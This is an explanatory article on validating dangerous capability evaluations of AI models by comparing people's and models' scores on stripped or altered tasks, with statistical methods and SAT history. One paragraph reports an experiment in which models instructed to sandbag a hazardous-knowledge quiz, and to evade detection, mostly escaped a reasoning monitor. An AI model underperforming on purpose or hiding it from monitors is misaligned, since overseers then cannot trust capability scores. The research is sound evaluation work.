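# Using human solvability checks to validate dangerous capability evaluations

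## What a dangerous capability test is supposed to measure

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone work with a dangerous virus or breaking into a well-defended computer system. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and non-profit groups run others. A human solvability check is a way to find out what a score means. People attempt the same tasks as the model, either in their original form or with something removed or altered, and their results show whether anyone could solve the tasks from the information given.

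Most dangerous capability tests in biology are written questions. A prominent example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the non-profit SecureBio. In the version that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes, each question sets out a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements about it, and the model gets credit only if it picks all the true statements and no false ones. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a simpler multiple-choice quiz on hazardous knowledge. Both are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Cybersecurity tests are more practical. The model typically receives software with a flaw in it, some programming tools and an isolated computer, and a program checks whether the model exploited the flaw. Some newer biology tests are similar. *ABC-Bench* (2026), for instance, has models act as agents with tools, and its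 designers prefer to check the files a model produces by algorithm rather than rely on a grader's opinion.

### What depends on the scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of capability, High and Critical, for each area of risk. It defines severe harm as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars.

| | High | Critical |
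|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
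| When OpenAI must have safeguards against the risk | Before release | During development as well |

The automated tests measure proxies for these abilities. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the level. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence, including how sound the tests were, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The group can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert probing. It can also recommend no further action if the scores stay below their thresholds, so low scores may end the inquiry.

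In the summer of 2026, this process affected OpenAI's decisions about developing and releasing an unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, given test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions first.

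An inflated score can lead a developer to withhold a useful model, including from people who defend networks, while a deflated score can lead it to release a dangerous model without adequate protection.

### Constructs, leaks and baselines

A multiple-choice test of bicycle repair might describe a faulty bicycle in each question and offer four possible causes. The construct is the skill or knowledge the test's author wants to measure, which here is the ability to diagnose a fault from its symptoms. Leakage is any route by which the answer reaches the model without that skill, either in training or during the test. For example, the author might have left the answer key in a folder the model can open. Contamination is leakage through training data that contained the task or its solution. It would occur here if the author had copied the questions from a repair forum and the developer had trained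 the model on that forum, including the replies.

A shortcut is a clue in the task that reveals the answer. For example, the longest option may usually be correct because the author took more care over the right answers than the wrong ones. A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks. For example, thirty shop mechanics might answer 70% of the questions correctly with ten minutes for each and no internet.

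Whether a high score on this test shows skill at diagnosis is a question of construct validity. The idea comes from psychological and educational testing, which measures things that can't be observed directly, such as reading comprehension or personality traits. In an influential account, the 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, psychologist Samuel Messick treated validity as a property of the inferences people draw from a score, so the same test can support one conclusion and fail to support another.

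He distinguished two main threats. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test leaves out part of its construct, as the bicycle test would if it had no questions about brakes. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when something foreign to the construct affects the scores, as the longest-option clue does. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies both ideas to machine-learning benchmarks. It also draws on Michael Kane, a later testing theorist, who proposed that testers state each inference between a score and a conclusion and look for support for each one.

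Many benchmark authors do much less than that. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. The review covered published benchmarks of all kinds, so it doesn't show how often dangerous capability tests, many of which developers keep private, have these gaps.

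### From a good score to severe harm

For a dangerous capability test, the inferences run roughly as follows:

1. The model scored well on these tasks.
2. It did so by using the skill that the authors had in mind.
3. It has that skill in general, including on tasks that the test left out.
4. With that skill it could help a person to do the real thing, or do it alone.
5. Severe harm would then be more likely than it is with the tools people already have.

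A good score is not reliable evidence of the intended skill when there is leakage or the test is faulty, and both problems occur in practice. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test in 2026 partly because of a leak. The testers had withheld the number of correct candidates in each task, but some interim versions of the model inferred it from a variable name containing "single_true". Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI believes that contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then succeeded by exploiting a different historical flaw that it recalled.

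Scores can also understate capability. Astra scored 63% on a set of 60 biology troubleshooting questions, many of which it refused to answer. OpenAI also calculates a cautious upper bound by counting refusals as successes, which raises the score to 90%.

A model that solved every task honestly might still lack the skill in general, because forty-one flaws in one engine are a narrow sample of what attackers do. Running the test again does not fix this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while covering too little of what it is meant to measure.

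A model that can answer questions may also not be able to help someone act on the answers. In biology, a novice may not know what to ask or may lack the practical skill to carry out good advice, and a written test doesn't measure either problem. This gap is narrower in cybersecurity, where the model can often do the work itself.

Finally, the model has to provide uplift, which means that people do better with it than with the tools they would otherwise have. OpenAI defines the High level in biology relative to the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found does not qualify. Measuring uplift requires trials with people, some of which are run in laboratories. Altered tasks mainly help check the earlier inference that a good score reflects the intended skill.

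### Why a low score is better evidence than a high one

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight developers had published about their biology tests. Four had released no information on whether they ran such tests. Benchmarks made up four of the ten biology evaluations at Anthropic, two of four at OpenAI and four of five at Google DeepMind.

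The most common benchmarks were VCT, WMDP and parts of LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's set of questions about everyday biology research. WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, meaning the best models scored so high that their results barely differed. VCT still left plenty of room for improvement, although the best model's score of 43.8% was about twice the 22.1% average of expert virologists.

Ho and Berg also doubted that the saturated tests had much to do with weapons. WMDP questions often resembled a science quiz. In ProtocolQA, one part of LAB-Bench, the model has to find errors added to published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

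They concluded that poor performance on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, whereas good performance is "highly ambiguous". This is because the benchmarks test, at best, one of several things an attacker would need. A model that cannot find a planted error in a common protocol is unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through a harder one. But even with a model that can find the error, the attacker still needs practical skill, equipment and a place to work. Leaked answers also usually raise scores, so they are a reason to doubt a high score but rarely a low one.

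Ho and Berg still did not dismiss high scores. Anthropic had just applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out dangerous help with weapons, and Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified. But they objected that the tests could show only that such help was plausible.

A low score is reassuring only if the model tried. OpenAI instructed Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on WMDP, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to evade detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. Because the models were instructed to underperform, the experiment is not evidence that they do so unprompted, but it does show that a low score from a recent model needs to be backed by separate evidence that the model tried.

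### What has changed since 2025

OpenAI now treats Astra as High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. Its evidence for the High level includes four written tests, with thresholds that come from the performance of experts:

| Test | Material | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Errors planted in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
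| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Unpublished questions, obscure to anyone outside the field | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in protocols from experts' own laboratories | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra fell short only on the test that draws on well-known published protocols. If memory of public texts explained the biology scores, we would expect Astra to do better on that test than on the others. This is only weak evidence against contamination, because the tests differ in format and the thresholds come from different groups of experts.

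Two of the four tests, the tacit knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench, may now be saturated, and OpenAI is considering retiring them. OpenAI calls the High designation precautionary and says laboratory studies may change it. The ambiguity that Ho and Berg described therefore still exists in biology, and OpenAI has chosen to act as if the high scores were genuine. For the Critical level, it has introduced three new tests that use unpublished experimental data, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them.

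Cybersecurity testing has moved further, because testers can watch a model carry out something close to a real attack. After the suspicious result on ExploitBench, OpenAI assembled 20 newer flaws, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor. Experts also had it attack widely used software without hints. Within 41 hours it had a working attack on the current official release of a browser, using previously unknown flaws. This kind of evidence avoids most of the inferences needed to get from a test score to real-world danger, but it isn't conclusive. Irregular, a security company that ran its own tests of Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

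### The idea of the check

Few dangerous skills can be demonstrated so directly, so for the rest, evaluators have to establish what a high score means from the test itself. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends confirming that performance does not collapse once evaluators control for shortcuts. Human solvability checks address the same problem by removing the information the skill depends on. In the bicycle test, evaluators would delete the description of the fault and leave only the four possible causes. This produces a stripped version, which lacks the information needed to solve the task honestly. A good mechanic now has nothing to diagnose and should get about a quarter of the answers right by guessing. If a model still gets 60%, it cannot be diagnosing bicycles. It may remember the questions, or it may have noticed that long options tend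 to be correct. Mechanics have to take the stripped test too, because the deletion may not have worked. If three of the four causes are absurd, anyone who knows bicycles can pick the fourth, and the model's 60% is not evidence of a shortcut. But if people with the skill cannot solve the stripped task and a model can, by a margin too large for luck, the model is using something other than the skill.

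## How comparing people and models on altered tasks works

The stripped bicycle test gives one score for the model and one for the mechanics. It also helps to know how both did on the original, so the full design has four scores:

| | Original version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | M0 | M1 |
| People | H0 | H1 |

A model's scores on the original and altered tasks show how much the alteration affected it, but not how large an effect to expect. If a model loses 20 points on reworded questions, it may have memorised the old wording, or the new wording may be harder for everyone. People's scores help distinguish between these explanations.

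Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this design to test whether OpenAI's models of 2023 could reason by analogy or only solve puzzles that resembled their training data. One puzzle was a three-by-three grid of digits with a blank cell, which the solver fills by working out the pattern. In the original, the blank was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it to random positions, GPT-4 fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people recruited online rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. When they replaced the digits with symbols, both scores barely changed (79.2% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for people). Neither alteration changes the reasoning the puzzle requires, so GPT-4's fall when the blank moved suggests that its method depended on the usual layout. Those models are long out of date, but the experiment still illustrates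 the design clearly.

### What an honest solver should score

An honest solver has the skill the test is meant to measure and uses nothing else. How well it should do on an altered task depends on the kind of alteration.

On a stripped version, the model should do no better than guessing, like the mechanics in the bicycle test. If the model and skilled people both fall to chance, the remaining text contains no usable clues to the answer, but the full question still might. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) illustrates this with a dataset in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A model that saw only the second sentence got some pairs wrong, but it got them right when it also saw a single noun from the first sentence, such as "camera", because the training data contained similar pairs with the same label. No one can judge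 a contradiction from one extra noun, so the model was using a shortcut that had been hidden by removing the whole first sentence.

An equivalent version of the bicycle test might describe the same symptoms in other words or list the causes in a different order. The answer and the method stay the same, so the score should too. If the model's score falls further than people's scores do, something in the original wording was probably helping it. A steady score is weaker evidence against memorisation, because a model can remember a fact well enough to recognise it in new words.

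For a changed version, the author alters a symptom so that a different cause is now correct. A solver that works out the answer should do about as well as before, while a model that relies on memory will tend to give the old answer. *LastingBench* (2025) used questions rewritten to contradict the originals, and allowed models to reply that they didn't know. On one dataset, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the rewritten questions. In a four-choice task, about a third of wrong answers would match the old one by chance, so only the excess over a third is evidence of memorization.

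A fresh version consists of new questions about new faults. These don't match up with individual old questions, so people's results mainly serve to measure difficulty. If mechanics score 60% on the old set and 50% on the new one, a 10-point drop in a model's score is little cause for suspicion. Fresh questions rule out memory as an explanation for a model's score, but they don't rule out shortcuts, because an author who wrote the right answers more carefully than the wrong ones last time will probably do so again.

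| Version | Honest solver's score | Model falls much further than people | People fall much further than the model | Both fall alike | Neither falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped | Chance | People can use something in the remaining text that the model can't | Leakage, a shortcut, or knowledge that the people lack | If both reach chance, no sign that the remaining text gives answers away | The remaining text is enough to solve the task |
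| Equivalent | Same as on the original | Reliance on the old wording, or separate trouble with the new wording | New wording is harder for people | New wording is harder for everyone | Consistent with the skill |
| Changed | About the same, with new answers | Memory of the old answer or method | The change is harder for people, or they remembered the original | New task is harder, or faulty | Consistent with the skill |
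| Fresh | Same, if equally difficult | Contamination of the old tasks | New tasks are harder for people, or have leaked to the model | New tasks are harder | No sign of contamination, though shortcuts may remain |

### The retained share

For stripped versions, the useful quantity is the retained share, which is the part of an above-chance score that survives the stripping:

retained share = (score on stripped version − chance) / (score on original − chance)

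Suppose every question has four choices, so guessing would score 25% on average. On the altered tasks, a model's accuracy falls from 85% to 55%, and people's accuracy falls from 60% to 30%. Both lose 30 points, but the model's retained share is (55 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 0.50, while the people's is (30 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 0.14. The people's share is lower because they now score only 5 points above chance.

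The reason the formula subtracts chance is easier to see if we assume that a solver either knows an answer or guesses at random. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 85%, since it gets a quarter of the remaining 20% right. By the same reasoning, a score of 55% on the altered tasks means it knows 40%, half as much as before.

The score expected from chance can differ from one divided by the number of choices. If option C is correct in 35% of the questions, a solver that always picks C scores 35%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) therefore compared its stripped-input models' scores with the score from always giving the most common answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where a model must mark every statement correctly, random guessing succeeds about once in 16 tries with four statements and less often with more, so the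 correction for chance is small. Stripping can also bias a model towards one answer regardless of the question. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) corrects for this because the raw score can understate how much the model has retained.

The retained share is unstable when the original score is close to chance. If the people in the example had scored only 35% on the original, the denominator would be 10 points, and three points gained by luck on the stripped version would raise their retained share by 0.3. Even with the example's actual scores and 200 independent answers behind each, the people's retained share could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.04 to 0.33, and the model's from 0.38 to 0.62.

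A retained share of 0.50 also doesn't mean that half of the original score was spurious. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) distinguishes between a dataset containing clues and a model relying on them when it has the whole question. An above-chance score on partial input shows only the first. A model might diagnose the bicycle properly when it has the symptoms, and pick the longest option only when the symptoms are missing.

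### The excess drop

For equivalent, changed and fresh versions, an honest solver's score should stay roughly the same, so the quantity to calculate is the excess drop:

excess drop = (M0 − M1) − (H0 − H1)

If a model falls from 80% to 60% and people fall from 50% to 45%, the model's excess drop is 20 − 5 = 15 points. The five-point drop among people is an estimate of how much harder the altered questions are, and the other 15 points must be explained by something else. In Lewis and Mitchell's grids, GPT-4's excess drop was 38.9 points when the blank was moved and 0.7 points with the symbols.

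The excess drop is a poor measure for stripped versions. It is zero in the earlier example, even though the model kept half of its above-chance score and people kept a seventh.

Economists call this subtraction difference-in-differences. They use it to estimate a policy's effect by comparing the change in a place that adopted the policy with the change in a place that did not. The method assumes that the two places would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Here, the assumption is that without leakage or shortcuts, the model's score would have fallen as much as people's scores did.

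A 15-point excess drop may still be luck. The variance of a score p from n independent answers is p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of the four scores add. With 200 answers behind each score, the standard error of the excess drop is 6.7 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 13 points, so the true excess could be from about 2 to 28 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many answers.

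Pairing is a cheaper way to narrow the margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference between two models' scores on each question, then averaging the differences. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation between questions cancels. The same method works for the excess drop when every altered question has an original. If scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5 for both the model and the people, the margin in the example shrinks from 13 points to about 9.

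Asking the model each question several times also helps, because it reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but it does not make the set of questions any larger. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the standard error of a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is 4 points, or 1 to 2 points when the comparison averages over repeated answers.

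Repeated answers from the same person, by contrast, widen the margin of error. Someone who misreads the instructions may get all ten of their questions wrong, so 200 answers from 20 people carry less information than 200 answers from 200 people. If each person gives m answers with a correlation of r between them, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the answers were independent. With ten answers each and a correlation of only 0.1, it is 1.9 times as large. In the example, if 20 people take the original and another 20 take the altered version, the margin grows from 13 points to 16, and the 15-point excess is no longer distinguishable from zero. Much of this problem goes away if the same people answer some questions in the original form and others in the altered form.

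Treating related questions as independent can understate uncertainty. On one reading benchmark, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored this. Ten rewordings of one question are also related, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than individual rewordings. Lewis and Mitchell calculated their intervals as if every answer were independent, although each person solved ten grids. Their intervals are probably too narrow, but the 39-point gap doesn't depend on the width of the intervals.

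### Points, odds and the ends of the scale

Percentage points are a convenient scale for comparing falls, but not the only reasonable one. A common alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The two scales can disagree about who fell further:

| | Original | Altered | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 85% | 10 | 1.21 |
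| People | 60% | 45% | 15 | 0.61 |

The model's accuracy fell by fewer percentage points than people's did. But its error rate tripled, and its odds of a right answer dropped from 19 to 1 to less than 6 to 1. On the log-odds scale, it fell twice as far as people did.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, explain why neither answer is simply correct. A test score reflects an ability that no one can observe directly, and is rarely linearly related to it. They illustrate this with a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14.

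If the lines for the model and people cross, for example because the model starts above people and ends below them, the difference between their drops remains on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. GPT-4's result with the moved blank is such a case. In the invented example, the model falls from 80% to 60% and people fall from 50% to 45%, so the lines don't cross. The model's drop is also much larger in log-odds (0.98 against 0.20), but some other scale could remove the difference.

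Economists have the same difficulty. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that two groups that would have changed equally in raw amounts generally would not have changed equally in logarithms. Reporting the excess drop on both scales is a sensible precaution, and the result should be treated cautiously if its sign differs between them.

The problem is worst at the ends of the scale. A floor effect occurs when a score is so close to chance that it can hardly fall. People who score 30% on a four-choice test can fall only five points before reaching chance, however badly an alteration affects them. On the hardest of Lewis and Mitchell's letter puzzles, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 about 20%. Neither score changed much when the puzzles were altered, but scores this low leave little room for a drop that would reveal a lack of robustness. A ceiling effect occurs when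 a test is so easy that a real loss of ability lowers the score only slightly.

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, which used puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Rewording the puzzles lowered the scores of people and models by similar amounts on average, but people had started much higher. People's errors therefore grew by a larger proportion, while the models lost a larger share of their margin above chance. Abdou and colleagues also counted how often solvers changed their answers between the original and reworded puzzles, and found that the models did so substantially more often than people. This count is a useful addition to the four scores when the altered version is equivalent to the original, because an honest solver then has no reason to change its answer.

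Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by choosing questions of middling difficulty. If the model and the people also start from the same score, whichever scores lower after the alteration has fallen further on any scale. Evaluators should choose the questions before looking at the results they plan to analyse. If they pick questions on which people happened to do well, those people will tend to do worse next time even if the questions are unchanged.

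### Looking at single questions

The four scores are averages, so a handful of leaked questions can go unnoticed. Exam designers check questions one at a time for differential item functioning (DIF). In *Differential Item Functioning*, Wallin and Huang (2026) define a question as showing DIF when test-takers from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly despite having the same level of the ability being tested. An overall difference between groups isn't enough to show DIF, because one group may know more. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call that overall difference *impact* and stress the need to "compare the comparable".

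The usual statistic is the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied to this problem at the Educational Testing Service. The analyst sorts test-takers into bands by their score on the other questions, then counts right and wrong answers to the question under study within each band. Here is an invented case:

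| Score on the other questions | People right | People wrong | Model runs right | Model runs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| High | 60 | 20 | 45 | 5 |

In the low band, the people's odds of a right answer are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and the model's are 2. In the high band they are 3 and 9. The people's odds are a third of the model's both times. To combine the bands, the analyst uses

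odds ratio = sum of (people right × model wrong / total) ÷ sum of (people wrong × model right / total)

where the total is the number of test-takers in the band, 130 in both. This gives 700/2,100, or 0.33. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF, and a ratio below 1 means that the model does better on this question than its other answers would lead us to expect. By the convention that Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, follow, a difference in odds of less than 1.5 times is negligible and one of 2 times or more is large. This question would be worth checking for a leak.

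Zeinfeld and colleagues tried the method on a chemistry test with 931 students and a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 test-takers. They ran six chatbots 20 times each and treated the 120 runs as "artificial students". As a check, they repeated the analysis 50 times with random groups of people in place of the chatbots, so any flagged question was a false alarm. The Mantel-Haenszel method produced scattered false alarms on many questions. Regressing correctness on ability and group produced none on the entrance exam and few on most of the chemistry questions. The researchers recommend the regression, used only on questions that separate strong students from weak ones.

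The direction labels in the study's published Mantel-Haenszel list are probably reversed. All 20 questions that both methods flagged have opposite directions in the two lists. On one chemistry question, the chatbots scored 92% and the students 43%, but the Mantel-Haenszel list labels it a chatbot disadvantage. If the labels are reversed, the two methods agree more than they appear to in the study.

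If one of the groups consists of six chatbots run 20 times each, it is closer to six test-takers than to 120, because all runs of a chatbot share the same training, including any leaked questions. A strong model may also score higher than anyone in the human group, which leaves no one to compare it with.

Matching on a total score also assumes that the test measures a single ability in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparisons between people and models are invalid unless the test measures the same thing in each. A model with excellent memory and poor vision can have the same total as a student with neither trait, and nearly every question would then appear to favour one of them. This assumption also affects comparisons between models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's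 models on 398 items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 13 items when all 398 contributed to one score, but only one when the analysis scored three kinds of item separately.

Leakage can distort the matching itself. In an example adapted from Wallin and Huang, a test has five questions, and leaks raise a model's log-odds of answering correctly by 0.6 on the fourth and 0.8 on the fifth. An analyst who wrongly assumes the fifth is clean and uses it to match the groups will overestimate the model's ability. The fifth question will then look normal, and the three clean questions will appear to favour people by 0.8. This explanation fits the answers exactly as well as the true one. If all five questions had leaked equally, DIF analysis would find nothing, and the model would look very capable.

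Altered versions offer a way around this. Wallin and Huang show that, in the simplest model of test scores, one comparison doesn't depend on how the analyst matches the groups. It is the difference between two questions in one group minus the same difference in the other, measured in log-odds. If the two questions are an original and its altered version, this is the excess drop for that question. This comparison, like the whole design, cannot show which of the two questions is responsible for the drop.

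### What the comparison assumes

The people's scores are a fair stand-in for an honest solver's only under three conditions:

1. The people have the skill. Novices start near chance and cannot fall far, so almost any fall by the model will look excessive. On a stripped test, they will fail even if an expert could solve what remains. Effort matters as well, and *H-ARC* (2024) warns that average scores depend on pay, time pressure and who takes part.
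2. The people have not seen the answers. Mechanics who had read the repair forum would do well on the original from memory and lose ground on a changed version, just as a contaminated model would, and the excess drop would hide the leak. For the same reason, no one should answer both versions of a question. When the researchers behind *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) took their own tests, they made sure that the people tested had not written the questions.
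3. The people find the alteration as hard as an honest model would. A much longer description may tire a person and make no difference to a model, while an unusual layout may confuse a model and not a person.

The last condition is the hardest to establish, because no one has an otherwise identical model that is known to be honest. Lewis and Mitchell tested part of it by asking the models where the blank in the grid was. GPT-4 located it in all nine positions and GPT-3.5 in six, so at least GPT-4 understood the new layout. Evaluators could also apply the same alteration to questions that the model can't have seen. If its score still drops more than people's scores do, memory of those questions cannot be the reason.

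Altering a question can also make it unsolvable. Abdou and colleagues gave three linguistics students the 99 reworded puzzles that most of their online workers had got wrong. The students judged ten too ambiguous and solved 67 of the other 89, so most of the puzzles were solvable, and the workers had missed them because the puzzles were hard or the workers were careless.

### Why a gap does not identify its cause

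Even when all three conditions seem to hold, an excess drop shows only that the alteration affected the model differently from people. Wallin and Huang make the same point about DIF, which can come from wording, translation, familiarity with a topic or a secondary skill that the question requires.

A dispute over letter puzzles shows how the wrong explanation for a model's failure can look convincing. The solver sees how one string of letters changes and must change another in the same way, for example by replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell found, as another team had before, that GPT models did much worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet. They concluded that the models lacked people's robust grasp of analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*,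 replied that a scrambled alphabet also requires the solver to count letter positions, which language models of the time did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to find the positions, it did about as well as people.

This is good evidence that the original gap was not purely a failure of analogy. It doesn't quite prove that counting was the whole problem, because the version with code could also reason at length before answering, while the version without it had instructions to give only the answer.

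With more recent models, the gap between people and models looks temporary. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five newer models puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. On the harder set, where people in the earlier work had averaged 51.5%, GPT-5.4 scored 97% and GLM-5.3 scored 30%. GPT-4's earlier difficulty was specific to particular models and settings.

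A model can show an excess drop and still have a good deal of real skill, since it may remember some answers and work out others. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), models generally did worse on unfamiliar variants of tasks, but the better a model did on a familiar task, the better it tended to do on the variant. In a dangerous capability test, a model may also refuse more often when new wording makes the purpose of a question more obvious, so evaluators should count refusals separately before they treat a drop as a sign of leakage.

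To find the cause, researchers need to alter the task again in a way that makes the competing explanations predict different results. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* does this for models that keep scoring well on stripped questions. It uses 368 new questions, some in the style of the old benchmark and some without its telltale cues. A model that had memorised the old questions should lose its advantage on all the new ones, while a model that relied on the cues should keep its advantage on the questions that still have them.

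## What people can solve when part of a test is removed

Researchers gave people tests with parts removed long before they gave them to language models. The best-documented dispute over the results concerns the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose reading section then consisted of long passages, each followed by several multiple-choice questions. *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) describes two experiments with 197 college students in which the researchers removed the passages and kept the questions.

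The students scored well above chance without the passages. Those with high verbal SAT scores tended to do better, and questions that were hard in normal use tended to be hard in the experiment. Katz and colleagues concluded that scores on the reading section depended substantially on things other than understanding the passages.

The correlation with verbal scores fits that conclusion. If the same students do well with and without the passages, the section may be measuring something other than reading, such as skill at taking tests. But the correlation also fits an explanation more favorable to the test: answering without the passage may take some of the same skill as reading it. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

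### How students answered without reading

In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave verbally able students in eight secondary schools questions like those planned for the revised SAT of 1994, but without the reading passages. They then used a questionnaire to ask the students what strategies they had used.

The students most often reported choosing answers that were consistent with the other questions, and working out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions and answers. For example, if one question asks why the author admired a beekeeper's patience, a student can reject an option elsewhere that calls the author's tone scornful. These strategies were more likely to produce right answers than the others, which Powers and Wilson considered less relevant to what the test is meant to measure. Powers and Leung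 (1995) reported the same pattern in a journal article, *Answering the New SAT Reading-Comprehension Questions Without the Passages*. Powers (1995) reanalyzed the data and found few differences between boys and girls. The title of that paper, *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task*, fits the view that students were using verbal reasoning to answer the questions.

The passages still helped. Viadero (1994) writes in *Testing Column*, a short report for Education Week, that the 350 students without passages did worse than 10,000 others who had them, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. That comparison probably understates how much the passages helped, because Powers and Wilson picked verbally able students for the version without them.

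In *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, Freedle and Kostin (1994), of the Educational Testing Service, defended the test with a different kind of evidence. They tried to predict each question's difficulty from 65 features, 46 describing the passage and 19 the question. The passage features explained a substantial part of the variation in difficulty, sometimes more than half, while the question features explained little. Freedle and Kostin argued that Katz's team had exaggerated the role of everything outside the passage.

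Katz and Lautenschlager replied in 1995 with *The SAT Reading Task in Question*. They stressed the high correlation between performance with and without the passages, and noted that the defence had assumed that the question features captured the factors unrelated to the passage. The two sides were partly addressing different issues. This kind of regression can explain why some questions are harder than others for students who have the passage, but it can't show how students without the passage find the answers.

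Better evidence for the defence came a year later. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, found that when there were more questions about the same missing passage, students guessed a larger share of answers correctly, and the difficulty of a question without its passage became a better guide to its difficulty with the passage. Surface clues such as the length of an option don't easily explain this, because they are present in a single question and shouldn't become more useful as questions are added. We would expect it if students were reconstructing the passage. Freedle and Kostin concluded that the test was probably consistent with a valid one.

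In 1999, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* reported that students taking the revised SAT's reading questions without the passages still did much better than chance. The study used two parallel forms, given with and without passages, and the scores of students without passages correlated strongly with their verbal SAT scores. It classed more than 60% of the questions as flawed and, like Katz's team nine years earlier, attributed the performance to factors unrelated to reading the passage.

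The digital SAT now has only one question for each short passage, as College Board's *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?* (2026) describes, so students can no longer compare questions about the same passage.

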